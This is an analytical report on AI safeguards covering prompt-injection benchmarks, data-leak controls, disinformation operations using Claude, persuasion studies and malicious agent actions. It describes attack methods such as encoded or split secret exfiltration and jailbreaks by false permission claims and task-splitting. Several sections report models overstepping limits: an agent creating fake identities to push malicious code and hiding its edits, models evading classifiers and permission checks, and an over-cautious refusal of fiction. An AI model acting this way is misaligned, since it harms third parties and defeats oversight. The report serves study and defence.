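A fixed benchmark sends the same stored attacks to every model. The testing company Gray Swan built one with Anthropic, other developers, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Participants in a competition attacked leading models in 28 scenarios where a successful injection might steal private data, destroy files or move money. The organisers then kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

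With no added safeguards, an attacker on this benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. Anthropic reports 15-attempt rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference in testing probably doesn't favour Claude. The attacks are harder to resist than most because the organisers chose ones that worked on several models.

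However, nobody wrote these attacks to target Opus 5, and the results don't predict how a model will do against an attacker who adapts. On the benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. In the browser test, which used adaptive attacks, the figure without safeguards was 31.5%. The models also rank differently on the two tests. Within 15 attempts on the benchmark, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time against Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5, but in the browser test, attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. The tests involve different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Still, a company choosing a model for browsing could easily pick the wrong one if it relied on the benchmark alone.

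Rahman and Kim's results show the same weakness on a smaller scale. GPT-4o would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of their ten openly worded attacks, but a few changes of wording produced leaks in every trial. Short tests can also mislead. The worst leak that Deep and colleagues found from the defence with security rules at both ends scored 0.05 after 25 rounds, but 0.95 by round 277.

Benchmarks also become too easy. Anthropic has retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum, which made it hard to tell which was better. Not long before, Opus 4.5 had looked far from safe on a Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts.

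Even a company's adaptive tests are hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reports an attack success rate of 0% across 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding test. The rate for Opus 4.8, a later model, is 7.03% in the coding table above. The later model may have been worse at resisting attacks, but the attacker may also have become stronger or the scenarios harder, and readers can't tell which from the published rates alone.

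Adaptive tests can exaggerate the danger. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests optimise against the test scenarios and get many attempts at each, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every failure. This objection is fair when the attacker has to target one company, but weaker when someone plants text on a public web page. Every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt with no extra effort, and any one victim is unlikely to notice a pattern.

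In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the zero successful attacks in the browser test with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The two are compatible because Opus 5 reached zero only with auto mode on; without it, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments.

### Controls that don't depend on the model's judgement

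Some controls work the same way whether or not the model has followed a planted instruction. They limit what the model can read, where it can send data, or which exact strings can leave the system.

**Document permissions.** An assistant can't leak a file that it can't open. The company assistant needs the launch memos to answer questions about the launch, but it doesn't need the payroll file. Permissions can also depend on where a text came from. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed by design if Copilot had never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This rule would also make the assistant ignore some relevant messages, such as a new supplier's warning about a late delivery.

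A stricter design divides the work between two copies of a model. Rahman and Kim gave one copy the secret and the tools and had the other read and summarise the web page, so neither copy had both the secret and the page. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the leak rate on the reworded attacks from 21.2% to zero, and 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages still named the main points. The design would be less useful for tasks in which the next action depends on the page's content.

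A simpler option for access keys is to keep them out of the model's context entirely. Deep and colleagues recommend doing this by moving sensitive operations into a separate service that the assistant can call. This doesn't help with confidential documents that the assistant has to read to do its job.

**Restricted outbound channels.** An operator can list the destinations to which an assistant may send data and block all others. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the agent was as easily fooled with such a list as without one and tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the list blocked every attempt. Rahman and Kim also report zero leaks with an approved list, but they note that this follows from their definition of a leak and is not an independent finding.

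In EchoLeak, the approved list for Copilot's window failed because a service on the list would contact sites that were not on it. An operator therefore has to check what each approved service does with the requests it receives. Lan and colleagues add that an attacker may take over an approved site or use one that forwards visitors elsewhere.

A list is also practical only when the assistant has few legitimate destinations. If it writes to new customers every day, the operator can't list all the addresses in advance. The system could instead ask the user to confirm each transfer, but users may approve these requests without reading them, or be unable to tell a real connection check from a false one. Both papers suggest tracking the data by labeling it when it enters the system and carrying the label over to anything the model derives from it. The system could then use the label to block a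 transfer even if the model had reworded the data. Neither team tested this, and customers of a closed product would depend on its developer to build it.

An exact-match output check is a short program that searches everything leaving the system for known secrets and blocks any match. No prompt can make it let an exact match through. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on systems with such a check. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the count for each of the two set-ups.) But they detected leaks with the same kind of text matching that the check used, and both would have missed a secret that left in an altered form. The result therefore shows only that no secret left word for word.

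Rahman and Kim tested planted text that asks for the secret in an encoded form. GPT-4o leaked it in 56.7% of trials with no check and in 50.0% with an exact-match check. An improved check, which reversed the encodings they had anticipated, stopped all of those leaks, but it missed every trial with another simple encoding that they had deliberately left out.

Attackers can also split a secret across several requests. When Lan and colleagues did this, the share of runs in which the first request contained detectable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%, although the attack also failed more often. They report zero leaks with a check for random-looking strings, but this is weak evidence for the check because the agent attempted no leaks in those runs. They suggest that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how information about the monitoring could have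 reached it.

A check for secret strings has to cover every way data can leave, including the reply, tool calls and automatically loaded images. Even then, it can protect only text that the operator can list in advance. An access key is easy to list because a thief can use it only if every character is recoverable. But the reason for a company's delayed launch can be leaked in any number of wordings, so the operator has to rely instead on limiting who can give the assistant text and where the assistant can send its output.

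## Disinformation

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant for fifty short posts praising the delayed product, each in the voice of a different customer. The employee might use them as sample copy for a training day or publish them from fifty fake accounts. The text is the same either way, so the input filter and the primary model have little evidence of which use the employee intends.

A political post can do harm because it is false, because it hides who is behind it, because hundreds of accounts repeat it, or because it plays on the fears of a particular group. Only the falsity is in the text itself, and a model can't reliably check claims about events after its training. The publisher chooses the accounts later, outside the conversation. Lawful campaigns also write different messages for different voters.

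Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. In one, an operator in Kenya requested political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous comments, and used the same template to promote retail brands.

Developers also want their models to help with political argument. Anthropic tests its models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing political views, and it treats refusals as a fault. With no standing instructions, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of these prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. A model that refused every request for one-sided writing would do badly on this test and couldn't help an honest campaign argue its case.

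### Which filters cover disinformation

Several widely used filters have no category for disinformation. OpenAI's moderation filter covers harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and Microsoft's filter has a similar but shorter list of standard harm categories. Llama Guard 3 has one category for false information about the electoral process, such as when, where and how people vote, and another for defamation of living people. An invented news story about a trade deal, or praise for a minister attributed to fifty invented voters, would fall outside both.

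Losing a filter like this changes little, because it already misses most disinformation. Even before the filter fails, p₁ is close to 1, so the residual success rate is close to p₂, the rate at which the primary model complies. The exception is false voting information, where Llama Guard 3 may add some protection.

Anthropic's usage policy is much broader. According to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), it bars deceptive political campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting. Automated classifiers look for signs of violations, and a threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. If those classifiers failed, the investigators would lose leads. That could matter more than failing to block a request, because hundreds of similar requests from linked accounts give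 investigators evidence that no single request contains.

### Requests for false or deceptive content

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a test of 600 election prompts based on how people use Claude. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but one. That one mistake could have been either a harmful answer or a needless refusal.

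Anthropic also simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Anthropic says these models also run with monitoring and standing instructions in deployment, which implies that the tests left them out.

A newer set of conversations, introduced in July 2026, has twelve scenarios, each run ten times. In Anthropic's examples, the simulated user wants to target voters by psychological profile, write code that helps clone an official's voice, or package fabricated election claims as viral content. The user starts gently and escalates. The table gives the failure rates from the September 2026 system card.

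| Model | Single harmful request, no instructions | Conversation, no instructions | Conversation, Claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.33% | 10% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 12% | 7% |

The margins of error on the conversations are 4 to 6 percentage points, so the models are hard to tell apart. The Claude.ai instructions greatly reduced failures in conversations about child safety and self-harm but made no consistent difference for disinformation, perhaps because their political part is mainly about treating viewpoints evenly. If an operator lost a filter and added similar instructions as a quick repair, they would probably do little to prevent disinformation.

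Some of the failures and near-failures were subtle. In one conversation, the user kept reframing a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. Mythos 5.1 kept declining, but Anthropic notes that while declining, it described how someone could construct such a list. It did better with a novelist's scene about a deceptive phone call on polling locations. It helped with the scene but left out the call script, which would have worked just as well outside the novel. Opus 5 refused to write fictional people's reactions to a debate because they could serve as templates for fake grassroots posts. A real novelist or teacher might find that refusal excessive.

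These are a developer's tests of its own models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often in the independent audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, but that audit used different requests and tested finished products from several companies, so the gap may not reflect a difference in how well the models refuse.

Evidence from real misuse is less encouraging than the 600-prompt test. One operator in Bangladesh, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic doesn't report which model the operator used or how many requests it refused. But the operator evidently got false stories steadily, so near-perfect scores on a fixed set of election prompts don't mean fabricated political news is hard to obtain.

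When Claude did refuse, operators usually settled for something close to what they had wanted. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusal may well have mattered to those people, even though the propaganda continued. On a platform built to manipulate elections in Malaysia, Claude identified one fabricated dossier as material for political defamation and balked at some of the work. The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. In a Russian state-media operation, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings, which anyone could also have deleted by hand.

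### Running a whole campaign

Writing posts is only part of an influence operation. Somebody also has to create the accounts, keep them running, watch which messages work and respond when a platform bans accounts. Anthropic uses a simulation of several social media platforms to test whether a model can do all of this by itself.

The model gets tools for creating or acquiring accounts, posting, and tracking results. It can read replies to its posts, and the simulated operator may change the campaign's objective halfway through. In one of the two scenarios, the model has to run a fake grassroots campaign that discourages people from voting for a particular candidate. In the other, it has to find divisions within a country's population and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels, which differ in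 the number of fake personas, the platforms, and the length of the campaign. It reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

Anthropic uses helpful-only versions to measure what the models are capable of. Their scores in July 2026 were:

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
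| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained versions of the same models refused the tasks.

An earlier form of the test showed a similar contrast. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the helpful-only version met 59.5% of 70 criteria in the voter scenario and 42.1% in the other, while the fully trained version completed almost nothing. These percentages aren't comparable with the scores out of 32, because Anthropic has since made the simulation harder and rewritten the grading.

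Anthropic's two sets of results measure separate limits on misuse: the model's ability and its refusals. The helpful-only score estimates how far an attacker could get if the model never refused, and the trained model's result shows whether it refuses when the attacker states the aim openly. If the model becomes capable enough to run a campaign, refusal will be the only one of the two limits left.

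The capability limit may already be weakening. In July Anthropic judged the helpful-only Opus 5 to be well below what an autonomous operation would require. In September the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. A model reaches that tier if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over time without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated, meaning that scores are too near the top to be informative, and because its targets are simulated. Both reasons are fair, but the test appears to have saturated within two months of an overhaul, so it can't offer much reassurance about the next model.

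The trained models themselves refused plain requests, so losing an input filter would probably not let an openly described campaign through. Their refusals are much weaker evidence about what happens when a user asks for the parts of a campaign separately. Operators in the real cases had Claude write employment contracts, build dashboards and organise census and electoral data by constituency. Many of those requests would look ordinary if their purpose wasn't stated. The operators also did much of the planning themselves, so they didn't need a model that could run a campaign alone.

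### From a finished post to an audience

Anthropic rates eight of the nine real operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Category One means content stayed within a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread further. The table shows these eight operations.

| Operation | What it produced or ran | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |
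| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonation of an activist, videos and posts | 2 |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 300 false stories, turned into videos | 3 |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans and posts in several languages | 3 |
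| Operation linked to United Arab Emirates officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts | 3 |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | 4 |

The amount of content is a poor measure of how far it spread. The French agency published in about 20 languages and supported its sites with more than 250 commenting accounts, but most of its articles drew little visible engagement. The radio operation reached further because it had a station and the cooperation of Russian state media. Anthropic concludes that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest genuine reach came through state media.

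The Bangladeshi operation's Category Three rating means that matching videos appeared on several platforms. Anthropic found no evidence that they spread beyond the accounts that posted them, so even this rating doesn't imply a large audience. Publishing through a state outlet doesn't guarantee one either. One post written with Claude for a Sputnik Moldova channel had about 2,000 views.

These cases may understate the danger. Anthropic stopped some operations before they could build an audience, and it can't observe what happens to content after it leaves Claude. It might also never learn of an operation that avoided detection and succeeded. At least two of the nine investigations began with outside tips, one from a group that tracks Russian influence in Africa and one from OpenAI. The cases could also overstate the danger. The Malaysian platform's dashboards recorded millions of views for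 a senior official's account, but those figures came from a company selling artificial engagement, and Anthropic couldn't verify them.

The scale also misses operations aimed at a few important people. Officials linked to the United Arab Emirates had testimony ghostwritten for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where the intended audience was perhaps a few hundred diplomats. The operation aligned with the Iranian opposition cloned an activist's Telegram account and used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran, who apparently didn't know they were being deceived. Ratings based on spread don't measure how much such conversations changed anyone's mind.

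### How well AI persuades

The best evidence on live persuasion comes from experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and humans argue for assigned positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and were not told whether their partner was human.

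The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared and could win cash prizes, shifted it by 8.3 points, and randomly chosen laypeople by 4.7. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

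The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The researchers didn't randomly assign false claims, so these are only associations across conversations. But they suggest that readers can't be relied on to catch a model's confident falsehoods when other safeguards fail.

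These results also show that refusals cover little of the relevant behaviour. Commercial models from four developers argued the positions they were given, and making a fact-heavy case for a policy isn't forbidden. An operator who wants this kind of persuasion apparently doesn't have to get past the filter or the model's refusals. Refusals might still matter if the operator asked for deliberate lies, but some of the models made many inaccurate claims when instructed to persuade with information.

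### Whether cheap persuasion changes much

One view is that making content cheaper to produce changes little without distribution. The French agency's thousands of articles support this, and so does part of Hackenburg and colleagues' own discussion, where they point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more. Their participants were paid, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A covert operator would have to find people willing to give a stranger that much time, and platforms may make it harder to create the accounts needed to approach them.

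The effects also faded. Among people who responded to a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

The opposing argument is that personal conversation at scale removes the need for a viral post. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each view of a social media post shifts a reader's opinion by 0.01 points. A thousand conversations that each leave a lasting shift of 1.9 points would then have as much total effect as 190,000 views. A human team would struggle to hold a thousand careful conversations a day, but a model could do so with little extra labour, and could also time them. An operator trying to influence next week's vote would care more about the immediate shift of 12.9 points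 than about what remains by the following summer, although the study measured opinions on policy, not votes.

The limit on reply length weakens this argument for ordinary social media, where people rarely read 294 words from a stranger. But the argument still partly holds, because the length-limited models matched some of the best debaters in the world, and an operator can run many copies at once.

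So far the documented operations fit the first view better. Most used Claude to produce articles and posts for an audience they didn't have, and the one that held live conversations did so through an activist's existing contacts. The second view is likely to become more important where distribution already exists. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind persuasive models could influence public debates by deciding which positions those models will argue for. An input filter can't prevent that, because the same company runs the filter and decides what the model argues.

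## Malicious actions by agents

A command takes effect as soon as an agent runs it, whereas a false story does no harm until people read it. The damage can come from a malicious user who asks for it, an outsider who plants an instruction in a file the agent reads, or an agent that oversteps while working on a legitimate task. Refusal training mostly helps against malicious users, because it teaches the model to recognise harmful requests. An agent that breaks into an outside server to finish a permitted exercise has received no such request to refuse.

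### When a refusal comes too late

Suppose an employee facing dismissal wants to destroy the files for the company's product launch. They ask the assistant to list the servers, find the backups, check which accounts can delete them, and write a script that clears out old files. These requests look like routine maintenance. If the assistant refuses only when asked to run the script on the live server, the employee still has the script and knows where the backups are. The refusal then saves the files only if the employee doesn't have permission to log in and run the script themselves.

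A simple calculation shows how much an agent might do before it refuses. If a task has n steps and the model refuses each one with probability r, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability

(1 − r)ⁿ

With ten steps and a 10% chance of refusal at each (r = 0.1), the model completes 35% of tasks and refuses at some point in the other 65%. When it refuses, it has already completed 3.6 steps on average. A test that records only whether the model refused would count every refused task as a success for the model.

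If an attacker can start a new session after each refusal and try each step three times, the chance of completing all ten rises to 99%. Real refusals are less random than this, because a model that recognises a step as dangerous will probably refuse it again. The attacker then has to disguise that step, do it by hand, or give it to another model. Refusals therefore probably matter most on steps the attacker can't complete any other way, and an average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the model refuses those steps.

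Developers can train a model to raise its doubts sooner. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to question a request's end goal earlier in the conversation than previous models, for instance by asking what a tool is for before building it. This helps against users who haven't prepared a convincing answer.

### Tests with malicious users

In February 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 49 malicious requests, running each one ten times. The requests included writing malware, flooding websites with traffic, and building software to monitor people without their consent. With no mitigations, the model refused 83.2% of the time. Anthropic then gave the model extra standing instructions and attached a reminder to the files it read to consider whether they were malicious. The refusal rate rose to 99.59%, and failures fell from about 82 to 2 in 490 attempts.

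The model's success rate on legitimate and borderline security tasks also rose, from 91.75% to 95.59%, so the extra refusals did not come from general caution. Like the Claude.ai instructions, both mitigations would keep working if a separate input filter failed.

The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test. The same model, without added safeguards, refused 149 of 150 malicious coding requests in an older test. Anthropic now considers that test too easy to be useful except for spotting a sudden decline.

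A second type of test gives the model control of a computer through its screen and command line. Its 112 harmful tasks cover surveillance, large-scale abuse, and producing and spreading harmful content. Without mitigations, Opus 4.6 refused 88.34% of them. The table shows the figures Anthropic published for newer models in July 2026.

| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Legitimate or borderline security tasks completed | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
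|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | 93.75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | 81.70% |

Anthropic ran the coding tests with Claude Code's normal standing instructions on and any additional safeguards off. Opus 5's score of 89% is well below the 99.59% for Opus 4.6 with mitigations, but the test conditions differed. Anthropic had expanded the set to 61 malicious requests, the newer of which may be harder, and it doesn't mention the file reminder this time. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1's refusal rates on both types of test as comparable to those of recent Claude models.

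Refusals of computer-use tasks have not improved steadily from one model to the next, and Opus 4.8 refused fewer than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8's rate works out to 41 failures in 224 attempts, compared with 14 for Opus 5. Most of Opus 5's improvement came on tasks involving gathering information about private individuals or producing fraudulent documents.

Tools can make a harmful purpose easier to recognise. For example, a request to post invented testimonials across review sites makes the deception explicit, and Opus 4.6 refused tasks of that kind. But Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were easier to misuse when operating a graphical interface, and sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. A model that refuses harmful requests well in chat may therefore refuse them less reliably as an agent.

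The middle column of the table may be the most relevant to real attacks. It includes tasks that attackers need to do as much as security staff, such as testing websites for weaknesses and running tools that map a network. A model that completes 99.82% of the tasks in this column will presumably also complete most of them for an attacker who gives a believable reason.

### What attackers' own records show

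Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes what the attackers asked for and how the models responded. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique, often just by claiming to own a system or to have permission to test it.

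The table summarises seven of the cases.

| Who used the model | What it refused or questioned | What it did | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding targets with traffic | Further changes, once the real purpose became clear | Built the basic tool | No attack documented, but the builder seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Bulk mailer | Misleading emails to strangers, until the mailer claimed they were former users | Built and ran the mailing system | Unsolicited mail, number of recipients unclear |
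| French-speaking credential thief | Unknown, because no conversation survives | Helped turn public research into tools for scanning and theft | Data taken from 54 systems |
| Spanish-speaking cryptocurrency thief | Looking for weaknesses in an app | Nothing further, but an uncensored model did the work | Data on over 1,300 users and several hundred wallets |
| Brazilian security tester | A risky exploit on a live site and a form for stealing passwords | Ran password-guessing attacks | About 1.9 million guesses in one attack, none successful |
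| Chinese-speaking operator | No refusal reported | Found a way to watch camera recordings without an account | Unauthorised access to recordings, but an attempt to take over a server failed |
| Operators of Hephaestus, an automated attack system | Little or nothing | Ran attacks from start to finish without human help | Several successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |

The model's refusal came too late in the case of the traffic-flooding tool. The builder first said the tool was for testing a home network's defences, and the model supplied it. When the builder began to mention Android TVs, the model objected and kept objecting, but the working tool already existed. The objections still had some value, because the builder understood little about programming and had to argue with the model over every repair.

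The model at first responded correctly to the bulk mailer, warning that the messages implied a relationship that might not exist and were close to phishing. It dropped this objection when the mailer claimed that the recipients had once used the same website. It even came up with its own innocent explanation for the evidence against that claim. The conversation already contained the information that should have made the model suspicious, so better access to context would not have been enough.

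The Spanish-speaking thief spent a long time trying to persuade the first model before switching to an uncensored one. Talos reports that the second model worked quickly and effectively. The first model's refusal delayed the thief but did not protect the app's users. An input filter on the first model's service would have had the same limitation, because it can't screen requests sent to a different model.

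Hephaestus avoided refusals by dividing the work. Its operators set up more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, wrote their instructions in neutral language, and gave no agent the whole objective. Each agent's model had little more information than a filter that reads one request at a time, so someone would have to connect the agents' activity across sessions to recognise the attack.

Permission prompts don't help when the user is the attacker. The French-speaking thief pre-approved 121 command patterns so that the agent could run them with few interruptions. Another attacker, who was building a chatbot for cryptocurrency scams, saved a general claim of authorisation in the model's memory. The claim then applied to every later session, so the attacker didn't have to repeat it.

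Some refusals held. When inexperienced users asked for attacks on companies' websites, models often demanded proof of permission. One model agreed to confirm weaknesses by reading data but refused to change anything on a live system, whatever the user said about a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws). In other conversations, inexperienced users sometimes got the model to continue just by repeating the words "bug bounty".

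These cases can't give a refusal rate because Talos doesn't report how many requests it examined or how many the models refused. Talos could also study only attackers careless enough to leave their logs behind. This could make attackers look more successful than they are, since people who gave up after one refusal would have left little to find. It could also make them look less successful, since more careful attackers may do better. Talos uses "guardrails" for both refusals and filters, and doesn't say which filters were running. Where a provider's filter was on, it evidently didn't stop the work either, so losing it would have made little difference to these attackers.

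Lack of skill limited some attackers more than refusals did. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), novices struggled to get beyond building the tools for an attack. Talos estimated that the French-speaking thief was only a novice-to-intermediate programmer, but the thief knew how to run an intrusion, and the model did much of the programming. The main danger from a model that complies may therefore come from people who already have some of the expertise.

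In November 2025, Anthropic reported on a more capable group, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The operators got past Claude's training to refuse such requests by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a security company and by giving it the work in small pieces. They targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic eventually detected the activity and banned the accounts.

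All these attackers lied about their purpose or hid it, while Anthropic's tests use malicious requests that the model should refuse. A refusal rate of around 90% on those tests is therefore compatible with the success that Talos found.

### Planted instructions that lead to actions

An instruction planted in a file can make an agent leak a secret, delete data or move money. Several of the tests in the section on leaks included destructive actions, so the success rates in that section apply here too.

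The model may have slightly more evidence that an instruction is planted when it asks for something destructive. If the task is to summarise some emails, an instruction to wipe a disk is so out of place that the model might stop. But many harmful actions look routine. An instruction to pay an invoice to a new account, or to install an extra software package, could easily belong to the task. Anthropic's file reminder encourages the model to be suspicious of what it reads, but the test described above measured the reminder's effect against malicious users, not against planted instructions.

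Another agent may also plant the instruction. In the tests described next, an agent given a permitted hacking exercise hid instructions where it expected other companies' AI coding tools to pick them up.

### Actions that nobody requested

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed access to the open internet to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

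| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used the identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI tools, to run malicious code.

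The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The 21% may therefore overstate how often Mythos 5 would have done this without help from earlier runs. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

AISI's own set-up contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. These instructions would be easy to add, but these runs can't show how well they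 would work.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos 5 sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. He was more surprised that AISI had left the network open. His point about the network is fair, but the agents were asked to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and deceiving a stranger goes well beyond that task.

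A second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models on the day AISI published its findings, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Some of the attempts in the two disclosures compromised outside systems.

Agents also overstep in ordinary work, though much less dramatically. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 occasionally sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, and that it aggressively acquired login tokens during internal use. Changing the instructions reduced this behaviour in programming but not when the model operated a graphical interface. Operators who rely on a system prompt instruction to restrain an agent should therefore test that instruction in the setting where the agent will work.

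Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of newer models and found Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched further agents with their permission checks turned off. For each model, these events made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was always trying to finish the user's task.

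That low rate can't be compared directly with AISI's because Anthropic counted individual completions, and a long task can contain hundreds of them. At a rate of 0.01%, about one in 20 tasks with 500 completions would contain such an event. This is an upper estimate, because the true rate is below 0.01% and the events probably cluster in difficult tasks. An operator would need the rate per task to judge the risk.

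In September 2026 AISI reported on a test of unrequested supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. The test was entirely simulated, again with the developer's cyber classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. A more capable model could complete more attacks even if it attempted them no more often, so the higher rate doesn't establish that Astra is more inclined to attempt them.

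### How much a filter would have prevented

AISI published no matching runs with the classifiers on, so neither of its tests shows how much the classifiers would have prevented. For Mythos 5 in the July exercise, working classifiers might have prevented anywhere from none to all nine of the affected runs.

A classifier trained to detect hacking techniques might have blocked the exercise itself, because the assigned task was hacking. The agent would then not have gone on to attack anyone, but it couldn't have done its permitted work either. But much of the worst behaviour consisted of opening accounts and writing persuasive messages to a maintainer, and those messages contain little that such a classifier would detect.

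An agent may also look for another route after a classifier blocks it, as Anthropic's models occasionally did. If the classifier doesn't cover the new route, the block only delays the action. A human attacker can do the same, but an agent can try many alternatives within minutes.

The open internet connection makes the July result harder to interpret. AISI says both the missing classifiers and the internet access differ from the conditions under which the public uses these models. An agent without internet access can't open an account on a public site, whatever its classifiers do. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run.

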